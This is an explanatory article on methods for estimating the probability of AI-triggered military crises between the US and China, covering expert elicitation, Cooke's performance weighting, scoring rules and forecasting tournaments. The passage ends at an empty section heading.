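# Estimating the Probability of AI-Triggered Military Crises: Expert Elicitation, Forecasting Tournaments and Fault Trees

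## Crises that military AI could start, and why their probability is disputed

An AI-triggered military crisis is a confrontation between states that starts or sharply worsens because an AI-enabled military system is used or fails. The system might be a drone that picks its own targets, software that sorts satellite images, or a program that defends a network by striking back at whoever probes it. For decades analysts have tried to estimate the probability of a related danger, nuclear war, including a war that starts with a false alarm. Their methods now include expert surveys, forecasting contests and diagrams that break an accident into its causes. People who work on the problem disagree about whether these methods can produce usable numbers for crises that begin with AI.

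Much of the disagreement appears in a dialogue on AI and security that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run since October 2019. It is a Track II dialogue, meaning regular talks between non-officials on matters that their governments find hard to discuss. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Sisson, one of the American participants, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that there is "no widely accepted analytical means" of estimating the probability of any one crisis that military AI could start, or even of a broad category of them. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, goes further in a reply in the same publication,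 writing that the probability "remains incalculable" because too little data exists on how AI fails in real military settings.

Sisson's claim is about whether a method is accepted, while Sun's is about whether anyone can do the calculation at all. Sisson's could be true even if Sun's is false, for example if Washington trusted a decent method and Beijing didn't. Xiao (2025), in a reply under the same title as Sisson's paper, offers a political reading that links the missing method to the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. If that is right, better statistics would solve only part of the problem.

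In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Knowing which incidents are likeliest would help the channel's designers decide which to prepare for first.

### Four phases and seven ways to start

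Sisson divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response.

An AI-triggered crisis starts with either a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not. In a reported case from spring 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board, according to a CNN report summarized in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026). *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) adds that the Americans believed the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". The account comes from one news organization and rests on unnamed sources, but the sequence is the kind that Sisson has in mind.

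Other states can see only what a military platform does, so a software fault and a deliberate order may look identical to them. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, another member of the dialogue, gives a cyber example in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, without an official choosing to act at that moment.

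Effect is the damage to people, infrastructure, military forces or the natural environment. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) describes a Russian drone that targeted propane tanks in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, with no link to a human operator. It missed, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. This started no new crisis because the two countries were already at war, but the same miss across a border between two countries at peace could start one.

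In the last phase, response, the harmed state may limit the damage at home, fight the forces it holds responsible, or retaliate. In Jiang's example, the second country reads the automated cyber response as an attack and hits back before it understands what happened. Retaliation may also rely on AI-enabled systems that can fail, so the last phase can lead back to the first. Anyone estimating the risk therefore needs at least two probabilities, one for a crisis starting and another for each further round of escalation.

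Sisson's initiators come in seven kinds, three of technical failure and four of government use. The examples in the table are invented.

| Initiator | What Sisson includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: identifiable error | Normal error in the AI model | Software labels a ferry a warship, and engineers trace the mistake to its training images |
| Technical: unidentifiable error | Black-box problem, malicious AI | A targeting system picks the wrong building and nobody can reconstruct why |
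| Technical: unintentional signal distortion | Interference from the natural world, including space | A solar storm garbles the satellite data that a warning system reads |
| Use: intentional disruption | Corruption, distortion, denial, flooding | A state floods its rival's surveillance network with false signals |
| Use: intentional destruction | Cyber or kinetic (physical) attack | A state orders autonomous drones to destroy a radar |
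| Use: accidental or unauthorized disruption | The same means as intentional disruption | A cyber tool spreads beyond its intended target and blinds a command network |
| Use: accidental or unauthorized destruction | The same means as intentional destruction | A drone swarm attacks a patrol boat without an order |

Real events won't fit neatly into the categories on this list. In the case of the Chinese ship, the initiator was plausibly both an error in the model and a human decision to rely on a chatbot for intelligence about nuclear cargo. The evidence needed to classify an event may also never become available. Xiao and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. This is a problem for statistics as well as diplomacy, because nobody can compute how often each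 kind of event happens without first classifying the events.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate nuclear use

The worst outcome of such a crisis is nuclear war, and there the literature has settled on useful distinctions. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, separate three routes between the United States and Russia:

- In an **accidental or unauthorized** launch, safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon launches or explodes without direction from leaders.
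- In a **deliberate** first attack, a state decides to strike on the basis of accurate information.
- In an **inadvertent** attack, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

In the inadvertent case, every weapon may work perfectly and every order may be genuine, but leaders misunderstand the situation, so this is the natural worry about AI in early warning and intelligence analysis. AI could also contribute to a crisis by the other routes. For instance, an intruder's software might corrupt a launch system, or better reconnaissance might let a state locate its rival's missiles and tempt it to strike first. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) divides the subject more finely, into seven classes of scenario (preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorized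 and misinformed), and warns that the classes overlap.

Sisson applies "accidental" to any AI-enabled platform, including drones and cyber tools, while Barrett and colleagues apply it to nuclear weapons. An accidental drone strike could lead to a deliberate or inadvertent nuclear attack or, far more likely, to a diplomatic protest. An estimate means little unless the forecaster specifies which of these events it covers.

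### The arithmetic of rare events

Probabilities of war usually come per year, and people are bad at feeling what an annual figure adds up to. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.99, and through twenty years 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.82. So the chance that it happens at least once in twenty years is about 18%. In general, for an annual probability p and n years:

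P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the years are independent. For military AI the first assumption is hard to believe, because armed forces keep adding these systems. If the annual probability started at 1% and rose by one percentage point a year, the five-year total would be about 14%, compared with about 5% at a constant 1%.

The obvious starting point for estimating p is the base rate, meaning how often events of the kind have happened in the past. Barrett and colleagues needed a base rate for US-Russian crises. Counting only the Cuban Missile Crisis gives one event in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. A looser definition of a crisis gives three events in the same period, or 0.06 a year, so the choice of definition triples the estimate.

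The record of incidents involving military AI is only beginning. A swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine around 2024, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Such cases can help show how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target, but they are poor evidence of how often such a mistake brings two governments close to war, because these governments were already fighting.

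Sun is right that the data are thin, but "incalculable" goes too far, because analysts have a standard way of estimating the probability of events that have never happened. Barrett and colleagues use it for steps such as a leader's decision to launch on a false alarm. They start by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the number of occasions when the event could have happened and didn't. After n occasions, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), which is about 8% after ten occasions and about 1% after a hundred. When n is small, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. For military AI, outsiders don't know n, and nobody has published a count of how many times these systems could have caused a crisis.

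A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. In Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, the probability of US nuclear deployments rises to 8.6% if nuclear posture changes, for example if China drops its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first or either side resumes nuclear tests. That figure doesn't include the probability of the change itself. If the change had a 10% probability, this path would add only about 0.9 percentage points to the overall probability of deployments. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends computing the probability of a whole scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, because each step depends on the ones before it.

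Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. If thirty happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low. But measuring calibration takes many resolved questions. A year without a crisis is very likely under both a 2% forecast and a 0.02% forecast, so it is almost no evidence about which is better.

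### When an estimate deserves belief

Estimates of the probability of AI-triggered crises cannot be checked the way weather forecasts can, so they have to be judged by a more modest standard. A credible estimate is calibrated where outcomes allow a check, similar across expert panels and methods, and reported with its range.

The first condition concerns who made an estimate and how. If a group's forecasts of ordinary political and military events come true about as often as it predicted, its estimate for a rarer event deserves more weight than one from a forecaster with no known record. But skill on questions that resolve within a year may not carry over to questions that may never resolve.

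An estimate is stable if a different panel or method gives roughly the same number. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) set out to measure this directly, through three workshops in which subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of escalation in the same hypothetical scenarios. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because two panels that have read the same books can make the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative, since an estimate that changes by a factor of ten from one panel to another mostly reflects who was on the panel.

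Barrett and colleagues put the average annual probability of inadvertent US-Russian nuclear war at 0.02, with a 90% interval from 0.0002 to 0.07. The top of that interval is 350 times the bottom. They also round nearly everything to one significant digit to avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the risk of escalation to great-power conflict into rough factors that multiply together, but it doesn't do this for loss of control over AI, on the grounds that the mechanisms are too speculative and the result would be "false precision". Published practice varies. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) found 67 numerical claims about existential hazards to compare, and they judged the methods on handling of uncertainty as well as on rigor.

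A wide range of probability estimates is a bigger problem for some purposes than for others. The National Academies committee doubted that a single overall probability of nuclear war would be useful for policy, but it saw plenty of use in comparing classes of scenario or the effects of different investments. Sisson wants a way to rank risks, and probability is one of three bases she considers, so the two governments may need only comparisons.

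Three kinds of method might supply the probabilities. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to ask experts for probabilities and combine their answers. In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for defined events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Causal models, which include fault trees and chains of conditional probabilities, split an event into steps or causes and calculate its probability from theirs. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide causal modeling into two jobs, building the scenario and then estimating how likely and how severe each pathway is. Sisson's four phases do a fair part of the first job, although she designed them to give officials a common structure for discussion and says her goal is "not to prove or to predict". Sun thinks nobody can yet do the second job.

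## Structured expert elicitation

Analysts use expert elicitation when there are too few past cases to estimate a base rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardize the practice in 1975 and found that its experts differed widely, as Colson and Cooke (2018) recount in *Expert Elicitation*. Much of the work since then has focused on how to handle such disagreement.

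Colson and Cooke consider structured expert elicitation ideal for quantities that can be measured in principle but not in practice, such as a new substance's toxicity to humans. AI-triggered crises are harder to assess because they depend on what a few leaders decide. Colson and Cooke cite a warning by the risk analyst Granger Morgan that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behavior.

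### From a question to a number

An elicitation starts with an event defined precisely enough that an outsider could later judge whether it happened. "Will military AI cause a crisis by 2030?" is too vague, because two honest judges could disagree about whether the same events counted. A better version might ask whether, by the end of 2030, the US or Chinese government will publicly blame an AI-enabled system for an incident in which one country's forces killed or injured members of the other's. That wording misses incidents that both governments keep quiet, but everyone on the panel would be estimating the same thing. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that writing clear questions takes the largest share of the effort in most studies.

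Next, the organizers choose experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI risks in general, recruited 272 people in 37 countries and required either two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Such credentials are a poor guide to who estimates well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with experience and publications but not with performance. According to Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, large panels aren't necessary, since most of the benefit comes with five to twelve people.

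Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates of crisis risk require people who understand both how AI systems fail and how the Chinese and American militaries behave under pressure, and that few people do. They also considered panels of simulated experts, an approach *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores by having language models play the panelists. Simulated panels are cheap to run, but they rely on the same kind of system they are assessing, and there is almost no ground truth about crises to check their estimates against.

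The organizers then teach the panel what the numbers mean. An expert who gives a 5th percentile should believe there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true value is below it.

After training, each expert answers alone and gives a range as well as a best guess. Cooke's method asks for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and the expert's confidence that the range contains the true value. Hemming and colleagues note that this order of questions reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 estimates from each expert, with written reasons, for a single ransomware scenario, and reports that such a process takes weeks or months.

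### Discussion and combination

The main protocols differ mostly in what happens after the first private estimates.

| Protocol | Discussion | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Organizers circulate anonymous estimates and reasons between rounds, and experts revise | Rounds continue in the hope of consensus; if none comes, the organizers calculate a group estimate |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | A facilitator leads an open discussion of the private estimates | The group agrees on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion |
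| IDEA | Experts talk openly, but their estimates stay anonymous and nobody pushes for consensus | Each expert estimates again in private, and the organizers take an equally weighted average or a median |
| Cooke's classical model | Optional; experts may discuss the problem but answer individually | Organizers weight each expert by performance on seed questions |

SHELF suits a decision maker who wants one answer with the reasoning behind it. But on a panel of Americans and Chinese, some of whom advise their governments, seniority or diplomacy could influence the consensus more than evidence does. Colson and Cooke warn that group methods in general can fail to overcome bad group dynamics.

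IDEA looks like a better fit, because experts hear the other side's reasons and then answer without having to defend a position in public. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applied it to AI risk, using the median of the first estimates to limit the influence of outliers and leaving experts free to keep their original numbers after the discussion. There is some evidence that discussion helps. Hemming and colleagues describe an earlier study in which discussion and feedback improved the final judgments of 58 experts, who worked in eight groups and answered 13 questions by email about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. But experts who have talked are no longer independent, so a crisis panel should publish both rounds, because agreement in the second is weaker evidence than agreement in the first.

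### How Cooke's model scores an expert

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed the model with two colleagues in 1988. It treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis to be tested. The experts answer the questions of interest along with a set of seed questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p, and call the shares observed over N seed questions s. The gap between the two is

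T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin counts as zero. The calibration score, C, is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large through bad luck. Statisticians read it off a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the usual line for calling an expert poorly calibrated is 0.05.

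An expert could do well on calibration alone by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question the organizers take the smallest span that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, then extend it by 10% at each end. If r is the fraction of that span that each of the expert's bins occupies, then

information = Σ p ln(p / r)

averaged over the seed questions. Suppose the span runs from 0 to 100. Percentiles of 10, 40 and 90 earn an information score of 0.07, and percentiles of 40, 45 and 50 earn 1.76. The formula rewards narrowness whether or not the truth lies inside the range, which is why the score is useless without the calibration score.

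An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration is below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the analyst's software tries different levels and pools the experts' forecasts at each one. It scores each pooled forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, then keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of calibration and information.

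Here is an invented case with three experts, ten seed questions and a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 77% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 23% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most precise but gets zero weight. Calibration typically outweighs precision in this way, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more. Suppose A, B and C put the probability of a crisis at 1%, 5% and 20%. Equal weights give 8.7%, and Cooke's weights give 1.9%. If the software had settled on a cutoff above 0.10, B would drop out too and the answer would be A's 1%, even though A and B are only two seed answers apart.

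Real panels can be just as lopsided. Colson and Cooke describe a study of what invasive species cost the US Great Lakes, in which nine specialists answered 13 seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from below 0.00000001 to 0.45, and only two of the nine received any weight. The forecast pooled from those two scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 for one that weighted all nine equally. The median estimates of damage were similar, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

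### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 panels run between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts they scored had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001, although all were established in their fields. Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score (calibration times information) than weighting them equally in 31 of the 33 panels.

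*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that comparing performance weights with equal weights in this way is circular, because the same seed questions and the same formula are used both to set the weights and to judge them. Cross-validation avoids reusing the questions, though not the formula, by setting the weights on some seed questions and testing them on the rest. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set weights on 80% of each panel's seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, but by less than before. On average, their combined score was about 3.4 times that of equal weights when tested on the questions used to set them, and about 1.4 times when tested on held-back questions.

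Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 panels with 516 experts, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them. Performance weights were less well calibrated on the held-back questions, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, so they won by giving narrower ranges. A government worried about being surprised might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges that equal weights give.

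The same paper tests whether some experts are better or just lucky. The researchers shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, which spreads any skill evenly. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 panels. It did so in 20. Some experts do seem to be consistently better at stating uncertainty, at least across questions from one field.

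Critics have found a smaller advantage for performance weights. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one seed question at a time from 14 panels, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine panels, a result that chance could easily explain. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 panels, but no significant advantage in a later study of 40.

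Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights, and they illustrate this with a coin that lands heads exactly half the time. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, so both deserve equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the pooled forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The arithmetic is correct and the bias explains part of the critics' result, but the example doesn't show how large the advantage of performance weights would be without the bias.

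Other researchers have also found mixed results. Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to their eight reef groups and concluded that performance weights can help, but that one can't know in advance whether they will. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels in which the true quality of each expert was known. Performance weights with an optimized cutoff did little or no better than equal weights on new questions, but without a cutoff they reduced the error by 13% to 19%. The cutoff may therefore exclude too many experts, leaving only one or two in the pool.

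Cooke helped write most of the favorable studies, which is a reason for some caution, but in the critics' results, weighting experts by performance does roughly as well as weighting them equally. The evidence for testing experts is strong, though the evidence that weighting them by their test results improves the answer is weaker, and the improvement is probably modest.

### How the combination rule changes the answer

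Suppose five experts estimate the annual probability of an AI-triggered crisis at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The organizers have no seed questions and want to combine the estimates into one number.

| Rule | Annual probability | Chance of at least one crisis in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.3% | 42% |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 1.4% | 13% |
| Median | 1% | 10% |
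| Harmonic mean (inverse of the average inverse) | 0.4% | 4% |

The highest result is 14 times the lowest, and nobody has changed their mind about anything.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one of the five experts is right and the organizers can't tell which. But it depends heavily on the highest estimate. Here the 20% estimate contributes four of the 5.3 percentage points, and without it the mean falls to about 1.7%. The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%, which seems reasonable when experts disagree by orders of magnitude, but a single estimate of zero would make the result zero. The median wouldn't change if the top estimate rose from 20% to 90%, which is useful if that expert is unreliable but a problem if they know something the others don't.

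Averaging experts' ranges causes a similar problem. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi imagine one expert with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another with a range of 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the full distributions keeps probability on both original ranges. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, equally weighted forecasts scored below 0.05 for calibration in 18 cases when built by averaging percentiles, but never below 0.04 when built by averaging distributions.

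Organizers should choose the rule for combining estimates before they see the estimates, and they should publish every individual estimate. Otherwise, whoever chooses the rule can pick one that gives the answer they want, and in a negotiation between rivals somebody will suspect that this has happened.

### Seed questions for AI-triggered crises

Cooke's model could be useful here only if there are seed questions that reveal skill at judging these crises. Hemming and colleagues say a good seed question should draw on the same knowledge as the main questions, take the same form, be neither guessable nor impossible, and preferably concern the future. Colson and Cooke add that almanac questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and performance on them doesn't predict performance on the main questions.

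To test their calibration, experts could estimate how often Japan will scramble fighters against Chinese aircraft next quarter, a figure that Tokyo publishes. They could also estimate a ship-recognition program's error rate on a test whose results its developers haven't released, or how many teams in an unpublished war game retaliated after an ambiguous drone strike. Past crises, such as the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan, are less useful because there are few of them and any suitable panelist already knows how they ended.

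The closest precedents are discouraging because most of the experts were poorly calibrated. Calleo reanalyzed a panel on political violence in which 15 experts answered 21 seed questions, including the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight world regions. All 15 had calibration scores below 0.001, and the standard method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. On a separate panel about terrorism and conflict, one expert in eight had a calibration score above 0.05.

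The seed questions are part of the problem. Cooke's calibration score assumes that they are independent, but a worldwide surge in violence pushes many of the answers in the same direction and makes every expert look bad at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 political-violence questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, though that figure depends on modeling choices. In the simulations, the standard score marked down as many as 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have marked down 5%. Correcting for this raised the real panel's scores, but the experts still came out as poorly calibrated. Seed questions about Chinese flights near Taiwan in six successive months would have the same flaw, so a crisis panel would need questions from unrelated areas.

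There is almost no evidence from any field on whether experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the main questions. Colson and Cooke found that researchers had later learned the true answers to the main questions in only two of the 45 panels run up to 2006, and in none of the 33 newer ones. Cross-validation shows that skill on some seed questions carries over to others, but those questions are more alike than a question about scramble counts and one about a decision on war.

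Seed questions are a better test of relevant expertise for some parts of a crisis than for others. A technical failure in the initiation phase, one of Sisson's four, resembles the things that engineers measure, so an expert who judges error rates well on seed questions probably deserves extra weight there. There are no comparable seed questions for a leader's response to an accidental attack, except perhaps ones based on war games, where the players know that nobody will die. It would make sense to ask about the two separately, with performance weights for the technical questions and equal weights for the political ones.

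Even technical seed questions need answers that both sides believe. Colson and Cooke warn that decision makers who doubt the seed questions will reject expert weights based on them. The best evidence on how military AI fails is in classified test reports, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to share those with a panel that includes the other's experts.

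## Forecasting tournaments and what they can score

Analysts using Cooke's model test experts on a dozen or so seed questions, then rely on their answers to other questions, which may never be checked. Organizers of forecasting tournaments mostly ask questions that events will settle, and they score every answer.

### How the scoring works

A good tournament question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say that ideally a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it means. Such questions are hard to write. In 1988 they asked whether various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and people could still argue about India, which had tested a device in 1974 but didn't declare itself a weapons state until 1998.

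Participants give each event a probability and revise it as news comes in. Once the outcome is known, the organizers usually compute a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Someone who put 90% on an event gets (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every event.

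Organizers can reward people who change their minds early by scoring each day's forecast and averaging the results. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster who says 30% for the first 60 days and 80% for the last 40 gets a Brier score of 0.31 (lower is better), while one who stays at 30% gets 0.49.

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the expected score is

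p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when f equals p. Many natural-looking rules don't reward honest reports in this way. If organizers used the absolute gap instead of the squared one, a forecaster who believed 10% would expect a score of 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero, so rounding down would improve the expected score.

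If only the winner gets a prize, forecasters may no longer do best by reporting what they believe, because a bold forecast that turns out right is the quickest way to the top of the table. The Brier score also does little to discourage misreporting of rare events. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports f expects to lose (f − p)², which is tiny when both numbers are small. Someone who thinks a crisis has a 1% chance and reports zero expects to lose 0.0001. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. The penalty is then −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, so a forecaster who reports zero for an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

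### The Good Judgment Project

Much of what researchers know about making forecasts more accurate comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast political and economic events, mostly less than a year ahead, and ran experiments to see what improved their accuracy.

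Choosing the right people helped most. The project gave the name superforecasters to its most accurate volunteers, about 1.5% of a self-selected group, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). Tetlock and colleagues estimated the gain from this kind of selection at 25% to 40%, and from training in probabilistic reasoning at 8% to 12%. Both estimates come from short-range questions.

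Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and now sells forecasts, reports in its post *Not So Fast* that teams consistently beat people working alone in its randomized trials. Pooling people's forecasts improved accuracy further, and the pooled Brier score was 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for everyone else.

The project's statisticians also improved on the simple average by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushing the result toward 0 or 1. The last step makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters have each learned a different fact that moves them to 30%. Their average is 30%, but a person who knew both facts would say about 62%, provided the facts are independent. A joint panel of American and Chinese specialists might well be in this position, since each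 side would know things about its own systems that the other doesn't, and a plain average would lose some of that knowledge. If the disagreement is just noise, the plain average is better, and the organizers can't easily tell which case they are in.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

All this concerned the near future, but Tetlock had also asked specialists in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, which he and his colleagues could score by 2022. The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to become a declared nuclear power, and the 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

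Three countries on the nuclear list changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Specialists who had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons forecast countries' nuclear status better than well-educated generalists did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When the specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. The specialists also beat a formula that always predicted the actual rate of change, even though nobody in 1988 could have known that rate.

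Specialists in secession and border disputes had no such advantage. Nine of the 40 borders changed, and the specialists scored 0.097 against the generalists' 0.092, a negligible difference. Errors on borders also grew over time about two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that experts understand the engineering behind a bomb well but have no comparably solid science of how states break up.

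Forecasting an AI-triggered crisis would involve both kinds of question. Predicting whether a targeting system will misread a radar return is more like predicting the engineering progress of a bomb program, while predicting whether a government will retaliate is more like predicting the politics of secession. On this evidence, specialist knowledge ought to help with the first question and may not help with the second.

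The study doesn't support much more than that. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and participants rushed through the nuclear questions in about an hour. The scale was also crude, running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Participants were told to round anything closer to zero than to 0.1 down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who gave an event a 2% chance and someone who thought it absurd would both have answered zero.

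The 1997 group also forecast whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat. The proliferation specialists thought it less likely than the generalists did, and they scored better, 0.01 against 0.06, because no one used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, ran a tournament on nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other major threats. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts for periods ranging from two years to the end of the century. The institute wanted to learn whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions indicates good judgment on long-term ones. Few of the experts were nuclear specialists, and only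 four of those specialists answered a question about nuclear use by 2024.

Participants first forecast alone. Next, they debated the questions in online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate and revised forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

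Questions about 2100 cannot be scored in time to reward forecasters for accuracy, so the organizers paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' answers. The second bonus is a clever idea, but it rewards knowledge of the group, and the group can be wrong. The participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of every risk. They might have understood the subject better, or only understood superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants.

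After four months, hardly anyone had changed their forecast. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence like good statisticians. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, which is easier to do when the answer is decades off. They support this with the finding that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but ordinary short-run ones.

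Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question by the time they came. Another doubted that a written comment thread was the right place to change minds about such complicated matters. Any US-China panel would have the same trouble, plus a language barrier and government scrutiny, so its organizers should plan to meet in person and not count on agreement.

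### What the short-term questions showed

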